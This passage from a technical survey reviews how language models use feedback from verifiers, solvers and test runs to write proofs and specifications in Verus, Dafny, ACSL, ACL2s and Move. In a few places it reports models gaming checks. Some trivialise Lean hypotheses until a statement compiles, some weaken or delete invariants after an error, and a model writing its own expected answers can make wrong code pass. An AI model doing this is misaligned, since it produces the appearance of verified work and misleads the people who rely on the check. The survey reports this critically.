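On these 460 tasks, Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71% to 57%, and Opus 4.5's from 92% to 87%. Opus 4.5 lost less but averaged 31 minutes and \$52 per task. Yang and colleagues compare this with 15 minutes and \$13.65 in the normal version and call it a fourfold rise in cost. But the lower figures are averages over all 849 tasks, including the easier ones that need no lemmas, so the rise on the same tasks is probably smaller.

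Having a proof already divided into lemmas matters more on the hardest code than it does on average. Tasks from the Kubernetes controller average over 2,000 lines of specification, and their human proofs rely on long chains of lemmas. Opus 4.5 proved 83% of these tasks when given the lemmas. Without them, it proved 41% of the 58 tasks that have a version without lemmas, at \$96 each, and Sonnet 4.5 proved 19%. On one controller task, Opus 4.5 spent more than \$500 and then reported that the solver could not connect the facts.

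Many of the controller's proofs depend on an inductive invariant, a property that every step of the system preserves. The property the developers want is often not inductive, because a step from a state the system never reaches could break it. An expert therefore strengthens the property until every step preserves it. Sonnet 4.5 rarely found such a stronger property, and Yang and colleagues attribute Opus 4.5's failures on the controller to the same problem.

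A partial proof can take the place of a plan. Atmosphere contained 17 proofs that its developers had nearly finished, with one or two claims still assumed. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of them when it started from the human drafts and 6 when it started from scratch. Drafts from a cheaper, weaker model did not save money in a trial on two tasks, though that is too small a sample to prove much. Sonnet 4.5 spent \$13.70 and \$18.20 on the two tasks when it started from o4-mini's partial proofs, compared with \$0.81 and \$14.70 when it started from scratch.

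The normal tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench supply finished lemmas that real projects usually lack. *SeVerus* (2026) raises this objection and tests coding agents with different amounts of the surrounding proof available. The 94% for Opus 4.5 therefore measures how often it completes a proof that someone else has planned, and the rate without lemmas is closer to what a new project would need. The checker can also divide the work, for instance through a prover's termination analysis.

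### Which error to repair first

A checker often reports several errors at once, and a loop that repairs them one at a time needs an order. AutoVerus and VeruSAGE use a short fixed list. They repair type errors first, because Verus attempts no proof until the program passes its type checks. They then repair failed preconditions about the length of arrays, possible arithmetic overflow, and invariants that fail before the loop. VeruSAGE adds invariants that fail at the end of the loop body. If no error on the list appears, the pipeline repairs the first error that Verus printed. VeruSAGE's planner chooses how to repair the error selected this way.

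*VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this order fails. The program is a Rust version of the summing method with a 64-bit total, so Verus must also prove that the total always fits in 64 bits. Verus reports that an invariant may fail at the end of the loop body and that the addition may overflow. VeruSAGE's list puts overflow first. When the pipeline followed that order, it used all five rounds without proving any additional obligation. When it repaired the invariant first, the program verified in the fifth round.

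The order matters because both obligations depend on the same fact. Once Verus can show that a pass through the loop preserves the invariant, the new total equals the mathematical sum up to $i+1$, and a bound on that sum rules out overflow.

Putting invariants above overflow in the list would not be enough, because no fixed ranking of failed assertions and overflows works for every draft. On the successful path, three later drafts each had a failed assertion and a possible overflow. The first two needed the assertion repaired first, and the third needed the overflow repaired first.

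To learn from such cases, Jiang and colleagues built repair trees. Starting from a failing program, they ran the pipeline's repair once for each type of error reported, did the same for each resulting program, and continued for five rounds. Each path through a tree is one possible order of repairs. They ranked paths that end in a verified program above those that do not, with shorter verified paths ranked higher. They ranked failed paths by the number of proved obligations and broke ties in favor of fewer errors.

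The VeruSteer selector is a small neural network that reads numerical representations of the program, the error messages and the error types chosen in earlier rounds, then scores the error types that Verus currently reports. It learned from 18,885 pairs of better and worse repair paths, both by imitating each choice on the better path and by scoring the end of the better path above the end of the worse one. In use, it follows a single path and adds no repair or verifier calls.

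On 1,270 test trees from programming tasks not used to train the network, VeruSteer raised the number of verified programs from 185 to 194, gaining 12 and losing 3. If the trees were independent, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.035, but several trees often come from the same task, so the evidence is weaker than that.

The gain is small largely because changing the repair order could rarely help. In 2,506 of the 3,224 trees, the default path never had more than one type of error at a time, so there was no choice of which type to repair next. In only 39 trees (1.2%) did a different order produce a verified program where the default order failed. The test set had 15 such trees, and VeruSteer recovered 12 of them. A perfect selector would have reached 200 verified programs on that set. For these pipelines and five rounds, the order of repairs explains very few of the failures.

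Context helps within that narrow margin. For the VeruSAGE trees, VeruSteer recovered 9 of 11 available successes and kept 12 of the 14 that the default order already had. A language model prompted with the program, the errors and the repair history also kept 12 but recovered 6. A fixed ranking that Jiang and colleagues learned from the data recovered 6 and kept 9. Differences of three programs are too small to rank the methods firmly.

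All of these scores come from replaying choices on stored trees. Each stored branch holds one sampled repair, and a fresh call to the model could produce a different one. Jiang and colleagues have not yet shown the gain in live runs.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFORGE*, defend fixed rules for a different reason, arguing that Dafny's errors fall into few enough kinds for program code to match each to the right repair. Their system turns an English description into a verified Dafny program with six skills, each a prompt with its own tool and success test. Two skills draft the specification and the code. If verification fails, a third classifies the error, using text patterns for 84% of cases and a model call for the rest. A missing invariant then goes to the skill that writes invariants, a gap in the specification to the skill that strengthens it, and a mistake in the code to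 the skill that makes minimal edits. After a type error, the system writes the code again.

With GPT-5.5 and at most five rounds, SkillForge verified 163 of 178 tasks (91.6%), while a general agent with the same model and five turns verified 82.0%. Some of that lead comes from better first drafts, since SkillForge verified 71.3% of tasks before any repair and the agent 65.7%. SkillForge also repaired a larger share of its failed drafts, 36 of 51 (71%) compared with the agent's 29 of 61 (48%).

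When Liu and colleagues removed the classifier and sent errors to random skills, the overall rate fell to 79.8%. If the first drafts stayed the same, 15 drafts were repaired instead of 36. The experiment probably removed more than the routing, because the classifier also passes the location of the error and a suggested fix to the next skill. Random choice is also a weak baseline. Letting a model choose freely among the same skills would test whether fixed routing is better than the model's own judgement, but the study has no such variant.

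The routing rules can misclassify errors. Liu and colleagues list a pattern that classifies an unproved postcondition as a gap in the specification. The summing method without its invariants fails with that error, although its specification is correct. The skill that strengthens specifications may edit only the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, so it could remove the error only by changing a correct specification. The system did choose the invariant skill for a factorial program with the same defect, so its classifier evidently does better than this pattern in some cases. Of the 15 tasks that SkillForge never solved, Liu and colleagues attribute 3 to misclassification.

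Only 86.5% of the tasks ended in a program that also matched a reference implementation, so about nine verified programs may not do what the description asked. The failure analysis also conflicts with the agent's reported success rate. It counts 36 tasks on which SkillForge succeeded and the agent failed, but a success rate of 82.0% means the agent failed on only 32 tasks in total.

Different budgets may explain why SkillForge's advantage over a general agent looks like the opposite of VeruSAGE's result for strong models. Liu and colleagues stopped their agent after five turns. In the general agent of Yang and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 ran Verus about ten times per task and almost never proved a task with a single run. Fixed routing may save turns that a general agent would spend exploring, which matters most when there are only five turns.

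### When the fault lies in an earlier specification

Each system described so far starts where the checker reports the failure, but the cause can lie elsewhere. Yang and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to prove the ten unproved lemmas in one Atmosphere file. One lemma stated that if you drop the first element of a non-empty list, the remaining list does not contain that element. After several rejected proofs, the model noticed that the list $[1, 1]$ is a counterexample, which meant no proof could succeed, and added the missing condition that the list has no duplicates. It proposed changes to five lemma statements, and the human experts agreed with all five.

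A weak specification causes the same trouble as a false one, and is harder to notice. Consider two Dafny methods:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  if x < 0 { r := -x; } else { r := x; }
}

method Distance(a: int, b: int) returns (d: int)
  ensures d == a - b || d == b - a
{
  d := Abs(a - b);
}
```

Both methods are correct, but only `Abs` verifies. When checking `Distance`, the verifier uses only the contract of `Abs` (its preconditions and postconditions), not its body. That contract guarantees only that $d \ge 0$, so for $a = 5$ and $b = 2$ the verifier must allow $d = 7$. The error appears in `Distance`, but no change to the proof there can supply the missing fact. The repair is to add a second postcondition to `Abs`, `r == x || r == -x`.

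Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAgent*, point out that most systems for writing specifications cannot make this repair. They start with the functions that others call, then move on to the callers, and treat each specification as final once it verifies. A weak specification passes because a weaker claim is easier to prove. When a caller later fails because of it, the system keeps trying to repair the caller.

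SpecAgent uses four model-driven agents to write specifications for C programs in a notation called ACSL, and the verifier Frama-C checks the specifications. A planning agent receives a list of the program's functions, calls and loops, and writes a plan in English. The plan covers what to specify, what each specification should mean, how the specifications depend on each other and in which order to write them. A generation agent turns the plan into ACSL, with up to three similar examples from a tutorial in its prompt. It may add annotations but not change the code.

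If Frama-C rejects the result, a repair agent receives the failures along with the failing function's callers and callees. It may edit any specification in the program, including one that verified earlier. In the example above, it could go back from `Distance` to strengthen the postcondition of `Abs`, then submit the whole set for verification again.

A critique agent then looks for weakness in specifications that have passed. It can accept them, send a local weakness back to the generation agent, or send a problem that spans several functions back to the planning agent. One of its tools is a small test program, which calls a function twice with the same input and asks the verifier to prove that the results agree:

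$$m := f(x); \quad n := f(x); \quad \text{assert } m = n.$$

With the weak contract for `Abs`, the verifier must allow $m = 3$ and $n = 7$ for the input 3, so the proof fails, which signals to the critique agent that the contract is loose. Adding the second postcondition leaves only one possible result for each input. The test covers only return values, so it cannot detect a contract that underspecifies what a function writes to memory.

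Fixed program code, rather than an agent, chooses which agent runs next and stops the process after ten agent calls. The repair agent determines where the fault lies.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on 50 C programs from 14 repositories, all with reference specifications. Precision is the share of generated specifications that are correct according to Frama-C. Recall is the share of reference specifications for which the system generated one at least as strong. A system that writes only trivially true specifications has high precision and low recall. The next table shows the results as they added one stage at a time.

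| Stages | Precision, DeepSeek-V4 (%) | Recall, DeepSeek-V4 (%) | Precision, GPT-5 (%) | Recall, GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 89.78 | 80.93 | 88.66 | 72.14 |
| With planning | 90.19 | 83.99 | 87.51 | 71.51 |
| With planning and repair | 94.79 | 82.08 | 94.34 | 76.21 |
| With planning, repair and critique | 96.82 | 88.95 | 96.10 | 82.77 |

Planning alone had little effect, raising recall by 3 points with DeepSeek-V4 and slightly lowering both precision and recall with GPT-5. Repair mainly removed wrong specifications, adding 4.6 points of precision with one model and 6.8 with the other. Critique added between 6 and 7 points of recall with each model.

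These steps don't measure the separate value of each stage. A plan may help more when a later agent can return to it, and there is no version with repair and critique but without planning. Each stage also adds model calls, and Ma and colleagues did not let the shorter versions make up the difference with fresh drafts. Most importantly, the repair stage combines local repairs with the return to earlier specifications. There is no version whose repair agent can edit only the failing function, which would show how much the return contributes.

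The comparison with Codex is closer to an equal budget. With DeepSeek-V4, SpecAgent cost \$0.62 per program and Codex \$0.71, and both took about 28 minutes. SpecAgent reached 96.82% precision and 88.95% recall, and Codex 91.69% and 82.42%. Codex called Frama-C only 2.3 times per program, compared with 25.6 for SpecAgent, so a fixed process that requires verification may account for some of the lead. With GPT-5, SpecAgent's lead in recall was larger, at nearly 15 points.

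The gap narrowed again with a stronger model: Codex with GPT-5.6 reached 96.14% precision and 82.39% recall, almost the same as SpecAgent with the older GPT-5. Ma and colleagues did not run SpecAgent with GPT-5.6, so it is unclear whether the pipeline would still improve results with the newer model. VeruSAGE's results with Sonnet 4.5 are a reason to test this.

Another test checked whether the specifications were strong enough for other proofs, using 811 claims about C programs, most of them about the absence of runtime errors. Frama-C proved 604 of these claims with SpecAgent's specifications and 523 with Codex's. On Atomthreads, an operating-system kernel and one of the larger programs, SpecAgent proved 109 of 239 claims, no more than Preguss, an older system that works forwards only.

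Between the second and the sixth agent call, the share of runs in which every specification passed verification rose from 36% to 62%, and recall rose from 87% to 90%. Both then stayed roughly level until the limit of ten calls. More than a third of the runs therefore ended with at least one specification that Frama-C had not accepted, even though the agents could revise any specification.

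## Feedback from verifiers and solvers

When an attempt fails, a checker may return as little as a single word or as much as a value for every variable in the program. The table ranks these responses by how much they narrow the search for a repair.

| Signal | Where it comes from | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Any checker | This attempt failed | Same result for a typo, a weak invariant and a timeout |
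| Syntax or type error | Parser or type checker | Place and kind of the mistake | Nothing about the proof |
| Failed obligation with its location | Verifier | The unproved claim | The cause may lie elsewhere |
| Violated requirement or conflicting set | Solver | The statements that clash | No sign of which one is wrong |
| Counterexample | Solver | Values that break the claim | The program may never reach them |

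A loop cannot always use the most informative signal, because the checks run in stages. A file that does not parse has no proof obligations yet, and the solver gives no counterexample for an obligation it cannot decide.

### From a rejection to a counterexample

When a verifier rejects a file without explanation, the model learns that the file failed but not what to change. Acceptance can be just as uninformative. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) points out that when a solver runs a generated specification without error, its output does not show that the model left out part of the request.

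Syntax and type errors come with a line number and usually an exact cause. They are common in languages that models have seen little of. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), a study of a verifier for C and Java programs, examined 1,652 errors, of which 383 (23%) were of this kind. Some syntax errors are trivial. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025), several successful repairs only deleted a stray word such as "code" in front of the formula, but in other cases the model renamed the variables and left the stray word in place.

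A model can also remove a type error by changing what the statement means. *Sage* (2026), a paper on translating informal mathematics into Lean, reports that models given only compiler errors often delete or trivialise hypotheses until the statement compiles. Suppose a model formalises "every prime greater than 2 is odd" and misspells the predicate for primes. Deleting the hypothesis that the number is prime removes the error, but the statement becomes "every number greater than 2 is odd".

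The verifier can locate a failed obligation because it links each claim to the line that produced it, but its error message describes the symptom rather than the cause. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) gives the example of a loop that moves elements from one list to another and keeps the sum of their lengths constant. The invariant is correct, but an assertion is placed between the removal of an element and its insertion, where the sum is one too small. The verifier reports only a failed assertion, which doesn't show whether the invariant is false or the assertion is in the wrong place.

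A verifier's error message can make a fault harder to find. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization*, made one small change to the code in each of 500 verified Dafny programs and asked the model qwen3-coder-next to rank the suspicious lines. The model ranked the faulty line first in 58% of programs when given only the code, but in 37% when also given Dafny's error message. It often chose the line of the failed postcondition, which could not be at fault because all the specifications were correct. The experiment used one model with a minimal prompt and did not test repair.

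Error messages can also lead models to make the wrong repair. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports that models sometimes weaken or delete an invariant when told that the loop does not preserve it. A weakened invariant may pass its own check but no longer prove the final claim.

A solver can also identify which statements conflict. If a set of constraints has no solution, the solver can return an unsat core, a subset that has no solution either. A core is minimal if dropping any member would make the rest solvable. For $x > 5$, $x < 3$ and $y = 1$, the minimal core consists of the two constraints on $x$.

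*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses minimal cores as feedback when a model translates a puzzle into constraints, and tests this on 77 problems with two open-weight models. The constraints may be unsatisfiable because the translation is wrong or because the puzzle has no solution. A model told only that they are unsatisfiable may drop a true constraint and so solve a different puzzle. In one graph-colouring problem, the core included the same colouring constraint every time. The model judged the constraint to be right, kept it, and correctly reported that the puzzle had no solution.

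Dafny outputs one counterexample for each failed condition, and in raw form it is a poor guide to the faulty line. Silva and colleagues first treated every line on the reported path as possibly faulty, which ranked the faulty line first in 12% of their programs. Adding the enclosing `if` and loop conditions and ranking lines by nesting depth raised this to 27%. Collecting several counterexamples raised it to 43%. They obtained each new one by inserting `assume false` into the branch that the last counterexample had used, which forced the solver to look for a failure elsewhere. The values and paths that a solver picks are partly accidental, so seeing several makes the common cause easier to find.

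### A counterexample that no run produces

The only invariant in the second draft of the summing method is the formula $s = i(i+1)/2$. The values $n = 0$, $i = 1$, $s = 1$ satisfy every fact available to the verifier at the return, but the postcondition requires $s = 0$, so they are a valid counterexample to the proof obligation.

But the program never reaches this state. For $n = 0$ the condition `i < n` is false at the start, so the loop body never runs and the method correctly returns 0. The fault is in the invariant, which is true but too weak to exclude $i = 1$.

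The verifier considers such states because it jumps to an arbitrary state instead of following the loop's passes one by one. In that state, the variables that the loop changes can have any values that satisfy the invariants. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for verification tasks, describes this method.

Suppose the programmer had written `while i <= n` by mistake. For $n = 0$, the loop runs once and the method returns with $i = 1$ and $s = 1$. The solver can therefore return the same three numbers for a program with a real bug.

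| Loop condition | What happens for $n = 0$ | Is $i = 1$, $s = 1$ reachable? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i < n` | No passes, returns 0 | No | Add the invariant `0 <= i <= n` |
| `i <= n` | One pass, returns 1 | Yes | Change the loop condition |

A model that confuses the two cases will make the wrong repair. If it treats the unreachable state as reachable, it may rewrite correct code or weaken the postcondition to $s \ge n(n+1)/2$, which holds in every state the invariant allows. If it treats the state in which the faulty program returns the wrong answer as unreachable, it will look for a stronger invariant that excludes that state. No such invariant exists, because a true invariant holds in every state the program reaches.

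For this method, tracing the run for $n = 0$ shows whether the counterexample can actually occur. In general this is harder to determine, because the counterexample may start in the middle of a loop, and no algorithm can always decide whether some run reaches that state.

### Counterexamples for Verus proofs

Usable counterexamples are hard to get in Verus. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a short function that finds the largest element of an array. Verus turned its proof into a 7,083-line query, Z3 returned `unknown`, and the log was 3,130 lines long. The values they recovered by hand included an array of length 1,681 with most of its elements unspecified. Verus's developers have dropped support for counterexamples because the values misled users.

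ExVerus has the language model write a much smaller query about only the failed obligation, using the program's variables. The model may fix some sizes, such as limiting an array to two elements, to make the query easier. Z3 solves the query and returns several sets of values, ten by default.

The model's translation may be wrong, so ExVerus checks the counterexample's values when the error concerns a loop invariant. It copies the loop body into a separate function, sets the variables to those values, and turns the invariants into assertions before and after the body. If the error is that the loop body breaks an invariant, the assertions before the body must pass and one after it must fail.

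Another model call judges whether the program can reach the state. ExVerus keeps the code and specification fixed, so the invariant or assertion is false and needs replacing if the state is reachable, and is too weak if it is not. In one program, the proof included the claim that the total in `sum[0]` never exceeds the counter `i`. Before the first pass through the loop, `sum[0]` still holds whatever the caller left there, so $i = 0$ and `sum[0]` $= 1$ is a reachable state. ExVerus limited the claim to $i > 0$, and the proof verified. The older AutoVerus had failed to resolve the same error message in 16 attempts.

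For each repair, the model writes five candidates. If any candidate verifies, ExVerus takes it. Otherwise, for invariant errors, it keeps the candidate that excludes the most counterexamples and starts another round, with a limit of ten rounds.

The table shows the percentage of the 146 VerusBench tasks that each method proved. The middle version puts counterexamples and general repair advice in the prompt but has no validation and no specialised repair step.

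| Model | Error message only | With counterexamples in the prompt | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.2 | 46.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.2 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| o4-mini | 69.2 | 68.5 | 74.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 88.4 |

Adding counterexamples to the prompt raised the success rate by about 1 point on average and lowered it for two of the five models. The full ExVerus system gained 6.6 points over error messages alone. Most of that gain therefore came from how ExVerus uses the counterexamples and from the larger number of candidates it tries per round, but none of the ablations separates these two causes.

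Yang, Sun and colleagues also compare ExVerus with AutoVerus, which it beats by much wider margins. The comparison with plain error messages is fairer, however, because AutoVerus's prompts depend on the error messages of an older version of Verus, and its success rate drops sharply on the newer one.

Even if the model makes little use of a counterexample, the loop can use it to filter candidates. Yang, Sun and colleagues changed one invariant in each of 187 proofs and allowed a single repair attempt. With one counterexample per proof, 71% of the candidates that excluded it passed verification, compared with 25% of the others. Using ten counterexamples instead of one raised the number of repaired proofs only from 100 to 106.

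### VERIMED and the dialysis machine

Counterexamples helped far more in an experiment by Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. Their system, VERIMED, translates 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine from English into logical formulas. One of the requirements becomes

$$\text{bolus active} \wedge \text{volume} > 400 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{alarm active}.$$

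They then wrote 65 questions with help from a language model. Each describes a state of the machine and asks which actions are mandatory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers, and Z3 checks whether the formula $M \wedge s \wedge \neg a$ has a solution, where $M$ stands for the requirements, $s$ for the state in the question and $a$ for the answer. If it has no solution, the answer follows from the requirements. If it has one, the solution is a machine state that meets the requirements but contradicts the answer.

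Hall and Eiers compared four kinds of feedback, each with one initial attempt and up to five repairs. The figures are percentages.

| Feedback after a rejection | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Rejected answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 55.4 | 12.1 |
| Generic rejection | 53.8 | 58.5 | 10.0 |
| Violated requirements | 46.2 | 80.0 | 59.4 |
| Violated requirements and counterexample | 46.2 | 98.5 | 97.1 |

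The first attempts were about equally good, so the differences arose during repair. Generic rejections barely helped, while feedback naming the violated requirements led to repair of more than half of the rejected answers. The 59.4% repair rate is wrong, because going from 46.2% to 80.0% means repairing 22 of 35 rejected answers, or 63%.

The test is small and narrow. The last step, from 80.0% to 98.5%, is a difference of 12 questions, all about one device and answered by one model. Hall and Eiers limit their claims to infusion-related medical devices.

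The design also favours detailed feedback. Hall and Eiers set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to zero for answers and repairs. Without feedback, the model therefore tends to repeat its rejected answer, so the 55.4% probably understates what five varied fresh attempts would achieve. The counterexample also nearly reveals the answer. If the model says that the alarm stays off, the counterexample shows a state with the alarm on, and the model only has to change that value. In a loop proof, a counterexample shows a state to exclude, and the model still has to find an invariant that excludes it. This may explain much of the difference between VERIMED's gain and the 1-point gain from adding counterexamples to Verus prompts.

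An answer counts as "correct" here if it follows from the requirements. As Hall and Eiers describe the check, an answer that omits a mandatory action could pass, because a weaker claim is easier to derive.

VERIMED also uses the solver to find ambiguous requirements. It has the model translate each requirement five times at a high temperature and compares the results in pairs. Translations $A$ and $B$ agree if no possible state satisfies one and violates the other. The solver checks this by looking for a solution to $C \wedge A \wedge \neg B$ or $C \wedge B \wedge \neg A$, where $C$ contains background facts, such as that flow rates are not negative.

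Twelve of the 64 requirements produced translations that disagreed. Two of them set thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, and their translations disagreed at exactly 200. The solver returns a state where the translations disagree as a witness, and the model uses it to rewrite the English. After the rewrite, the translations of all 12 requirements agreed. The model's consistent reading may still not be what the engineer meant, so VERIMED gives the new wording to the user for review. The check also can't detect a requirement that the model misreads the same way five times.

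### More feedback is not always better

VERIMED's results suggest that a loop should pass on everything the checker produces, but Medley and Manolios (2026) found otherwise in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*. They had models use the theorem prover ACL2s to prove that recursive functions always stop. The proof needs a measure, which is a function that maps the arguments to a natural number that gets smaller at every recursive call. It is the counterpart of the shrinking quantity that Dafny uses for loops.

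One of their examples stops when $x < 0$ and otherwise calls itself with $x + y$ and $y - 1$. While $y$ is positive, $x$ rises, so $x$ alone is not a measure. The formula $m(x, y) = (y+1)^2 + 2x$ works, because

$$m(x, y) - m(x+y,\, y-1) = (y+1)^2 + 2x - y^2 - 2(x+y) = 1.$$

The model proposes a measure, and ACL2s first checks that it is well formed and returns the right type. The prover then tries to show that the measure decreases. If the proof fails, ACL2s searches for a counterexample, that is, arguments for which the measure does not decrease. The model receives the counterexample if ACL2s finds one, and the prover's diagnostics otherwise.

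Medley and Manolios compared four levels of feedback, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No feedback |
| Last attempt | The rejected measure |
| Admission | Syntax and type errors |
| Verification | Counterexample or diagnostics from the failed proof |

Medley and Manolios ran each level above "nothing" both with and without a history of earlier rounds. Because the levels are nested, a difference between neighbouring levels shows the effect of the added information. The models were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, both open-weight, and each problem had a limit of 30 minutes. To avoid problems that the models might have memorised, they built new functions by joining two existing ones with a flag. The flag never changes during a run, so each call follows only one of the two original functions.

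For both models, verification feedback without history solved the most problems per model call and per minute. Adding the history made results worse, even though the prompt then contained strictly more information. Showing gpt-oss-120b only its last failed attempt worked better than showing it all its attempts with their errors. Giving the model the prover's full output, as a human user sees it, also worked worse than the more selective settings.

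The setting with no feedback was among the four best for gpt-oss-120b. Its shorter prompts let the model make more attempts in 30 minutes, but it also ranked in the top four per call, so speed does not fully explain the result. Medley and Manolios suggest that repeated sampling is a reasonably good way to find proofs. They point to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which receives no error messages and whose success rate on miniF2F rises from 55% with one sample to 73% with 1,024. Li and Li tested the value of diagnostics more strictly in Lean, using controls that swapped in another theorem's failed proof, and found that no kind of feedback clearly beat plain retrying.

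This may be partly because much of the feedback concerned trivial mistakes. For gpt-oss-120b, admission errors were more common than failed proofs. Typical causes were unbalanced parentheses and functions that work differently in ACL2, such as `floor`, which takes two arguments there. The model also sometimes got stuck in its reasoning. In one case it tried 3,121 as a constant in its formula, then 3,122, then 3,123, and so on until it filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

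### Letting the prover split the problem

The largest gain in the same study came from having ACL2s divide the work. Its automatic termination analysis breaks a function into individual loops. When it cannot prove that a loop stops, it isolates that loop as a small function. Medley and Manolios passed this function to the model, which searched for a measure using verification feedback without history. They then gave the measure to the analysis as a hint and repeated the process until the prover had assembled a proof for the whole function or time ran out.

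The combination solved 39% more problems than the best model alone and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis alone. Running the two side by side helped a little, because the analysis solved nine problems that the model missed, but the combination still did better.

A further experiment by Medley and Manolios suggests why. If a model solves the two parts of a joined function with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and divides the problem perfectly, it should solve the whole with probability $p_1 p_2$. The division is easy in principle. Each call changes the arguments of only one part, so one part's measure shrinks while the other's stays the same, and the sum of the two is a measure for the joined function. They ran gpt-oss-120b twenty times on each of ten difficult joined problems. On seven, it did no better than $p_1 p_2$, and often worse. Explaining in the prompt how the function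 had been built and how to divide it made little difference.

The joined functions suit this method well because they consist of two independent parts that the analysis can separate exactly. The gain would probably be smaller for functions whose loops depend on each other. Still, the isolated loop is precise feedback, because it shows what remains to be proved and leaves out the rest of the function.

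### Taking the prover's feedback away

In *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs*, Fu, Xu and Kim (2025) removed the verifier's feedback from a loop but kept the number of rounds the same. Their system, MSG, writes specifications for existing code in Move, a language for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Four agents each write one kind of clause: postconditions, the conditions under which a function aborts, the global data it may modify, and loop invariants. Another agent merges their work.

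The Move Prover then checks the result. The specification passes, fails with a counterexample, times out, or does not compile. After a failure, the next prompt contains the prover's message, any counterexample, a summary by a language model, and ready-made advice for common errors. MSG runs for up to five rounds.

On 357 functions from the libraries of the Aptos blockchain, MSG, using OpenAI's o3-mini, produced a specification that the prover accepted for 300 (84.0%). Without the prover's feedback, it did so for 253 (70.9%). Fu and colleagues counted a function as solved if any of three trials succeeded. Removing the feedback reduced the number of accepted clauses by a larger proportion, from 876 to 590, and the number of functions with accepted loop invariants from 14 of 17 to 7.

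A simpler version of the system, with one prompt for all four kinds of clause, shows when the feedback helps.

| Version with one prompt | With prover feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in round 1 | 132 | 140 |
| Solved in rounds 2 to 5 | 59 | 7 |
| Share of all 357 functions | 53.5% | 41.1% |

Later rounds helped very little without feedback, which is evidence that the feedback and not just the extra rounds produced the gain. This does not compare feedback with fresh attempts, because Fu and colleagues do not describe those later rounds as independent draws from the original prompt. Changing the design mattered more than adding the feedback. Dividing the work among four agents raised the success rate from 53.5% to 84.0%, though that version also added the error summaries, the ready-made advice and automatic fixes for common mistakes.

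Weak specifications can also pass the prover, but the accepted ones were fairly strong. They implied 82% of the clauses that experts wrote for the same libraries, and most of the missing clauses described when a function aborts.

### Which failures newer models repair

Models have become much stronger since most of these experiments, but feedback still makes a large difference to some of them. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five recent models to prove that the two programs in each of 200 pairs behave the same. A proof divides the programs into matching fragments and states, for each pair of fragments, what holds before and after they run. A checker tests whether the steps fit together, and the solver cvc5 tests the claims the model left unproved.

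The models' first responses passed in 56.4% of cases. With up to three proofs per task and feedback on failed steps, the pass rate rose to 79.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 54.5% to 97.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna from 40.5% to 73.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored 94% without feedback, so it had little room to improve. Wang and colleagues compare the first response with the best of several, so some of the rise may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback.

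They also sorted the rejected first responses by the check that failed.

| First check that failed | Rejected responses | Accepted later |
|---|---|---|
| The response did not parse | 170 | 126 (74.1%) |
| A proof step was invalid | 159 | 125 (78.6%) |
| A local claim failed its check | 61 | 35 (57.4%) |
| The proof reached the wrong goal | 46 | 17 (37.0%) |

These counts add up to 303 repaired proofs, but the rise from 56.4% to 79.7% corresponds to only 233, so the recovery rates are probably too high. If their order is right, models repaired formatting mistakes and invalid steps more easily than false claims.

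The separate checks matter because a proof can fail even when all its claims are true. In 32 of 542 first responses, cvc5 confirmed every claim the model had left unproved but refuted a link between them. GPT-6-Luna wrote 23 of the 32, and in 19 of those the facts established after one fragment were not enough to establish what the next fragment required. Feedback that identifies the failed link is more useful here than feedback that reports only that the proof failed.

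Asking models to check their own claims would use fewer resources, and their answers matched cvc5's on 98.8% of individual claims. However, most claims were true, and the models accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 that cvc5 refuted.

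## Feedback from running the code

A verifier checks a program without running it. Running the program shows its output on a particular input, the line where it crashed, and the time and memory it used. A run also exercises the compiler, external libraries, other programs and the hardware, which a proof usually takes for granted. AxDafny's loop had no feedback from running the code, so it accepted verified programs that were too slow for the original competition tests.

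Unlike a proof, a run covers only the inputs that someone chose. Timing the summing method with $n$ equal to a billion would show that the loop makes a billion passes, while the formula $n(n+1)/2$ needs three operations, but it would guarantee nothing about any other $n$.

Tests also need correct answers to compare results against, because a wrong number, unlike a crash, isn't obviously a failure. If the model that wrote the code also writes the expected answers, it can misread the task the same way in both, so the tests can pass even though the code is wrong.

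### Security software that passed the prover

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, combined proof and execution in one loop that gave coding agents feedback from four kinds of check. The agents, which used first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that the verifier GNATprove can check. The software includes encryption algorithms, network protocols and a messaging client. It has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proved obligations, counting one component that a person wrote.

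| Check | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The code meets its specification on all inputs | Anything the specification leaves out |
| Known-answer tests | Outputs match published test data byte for byte | Errors on other inputs |
| Interoperability tests | The program works with independent software such as OpenSSH | Errors that the exchange does not trigger |
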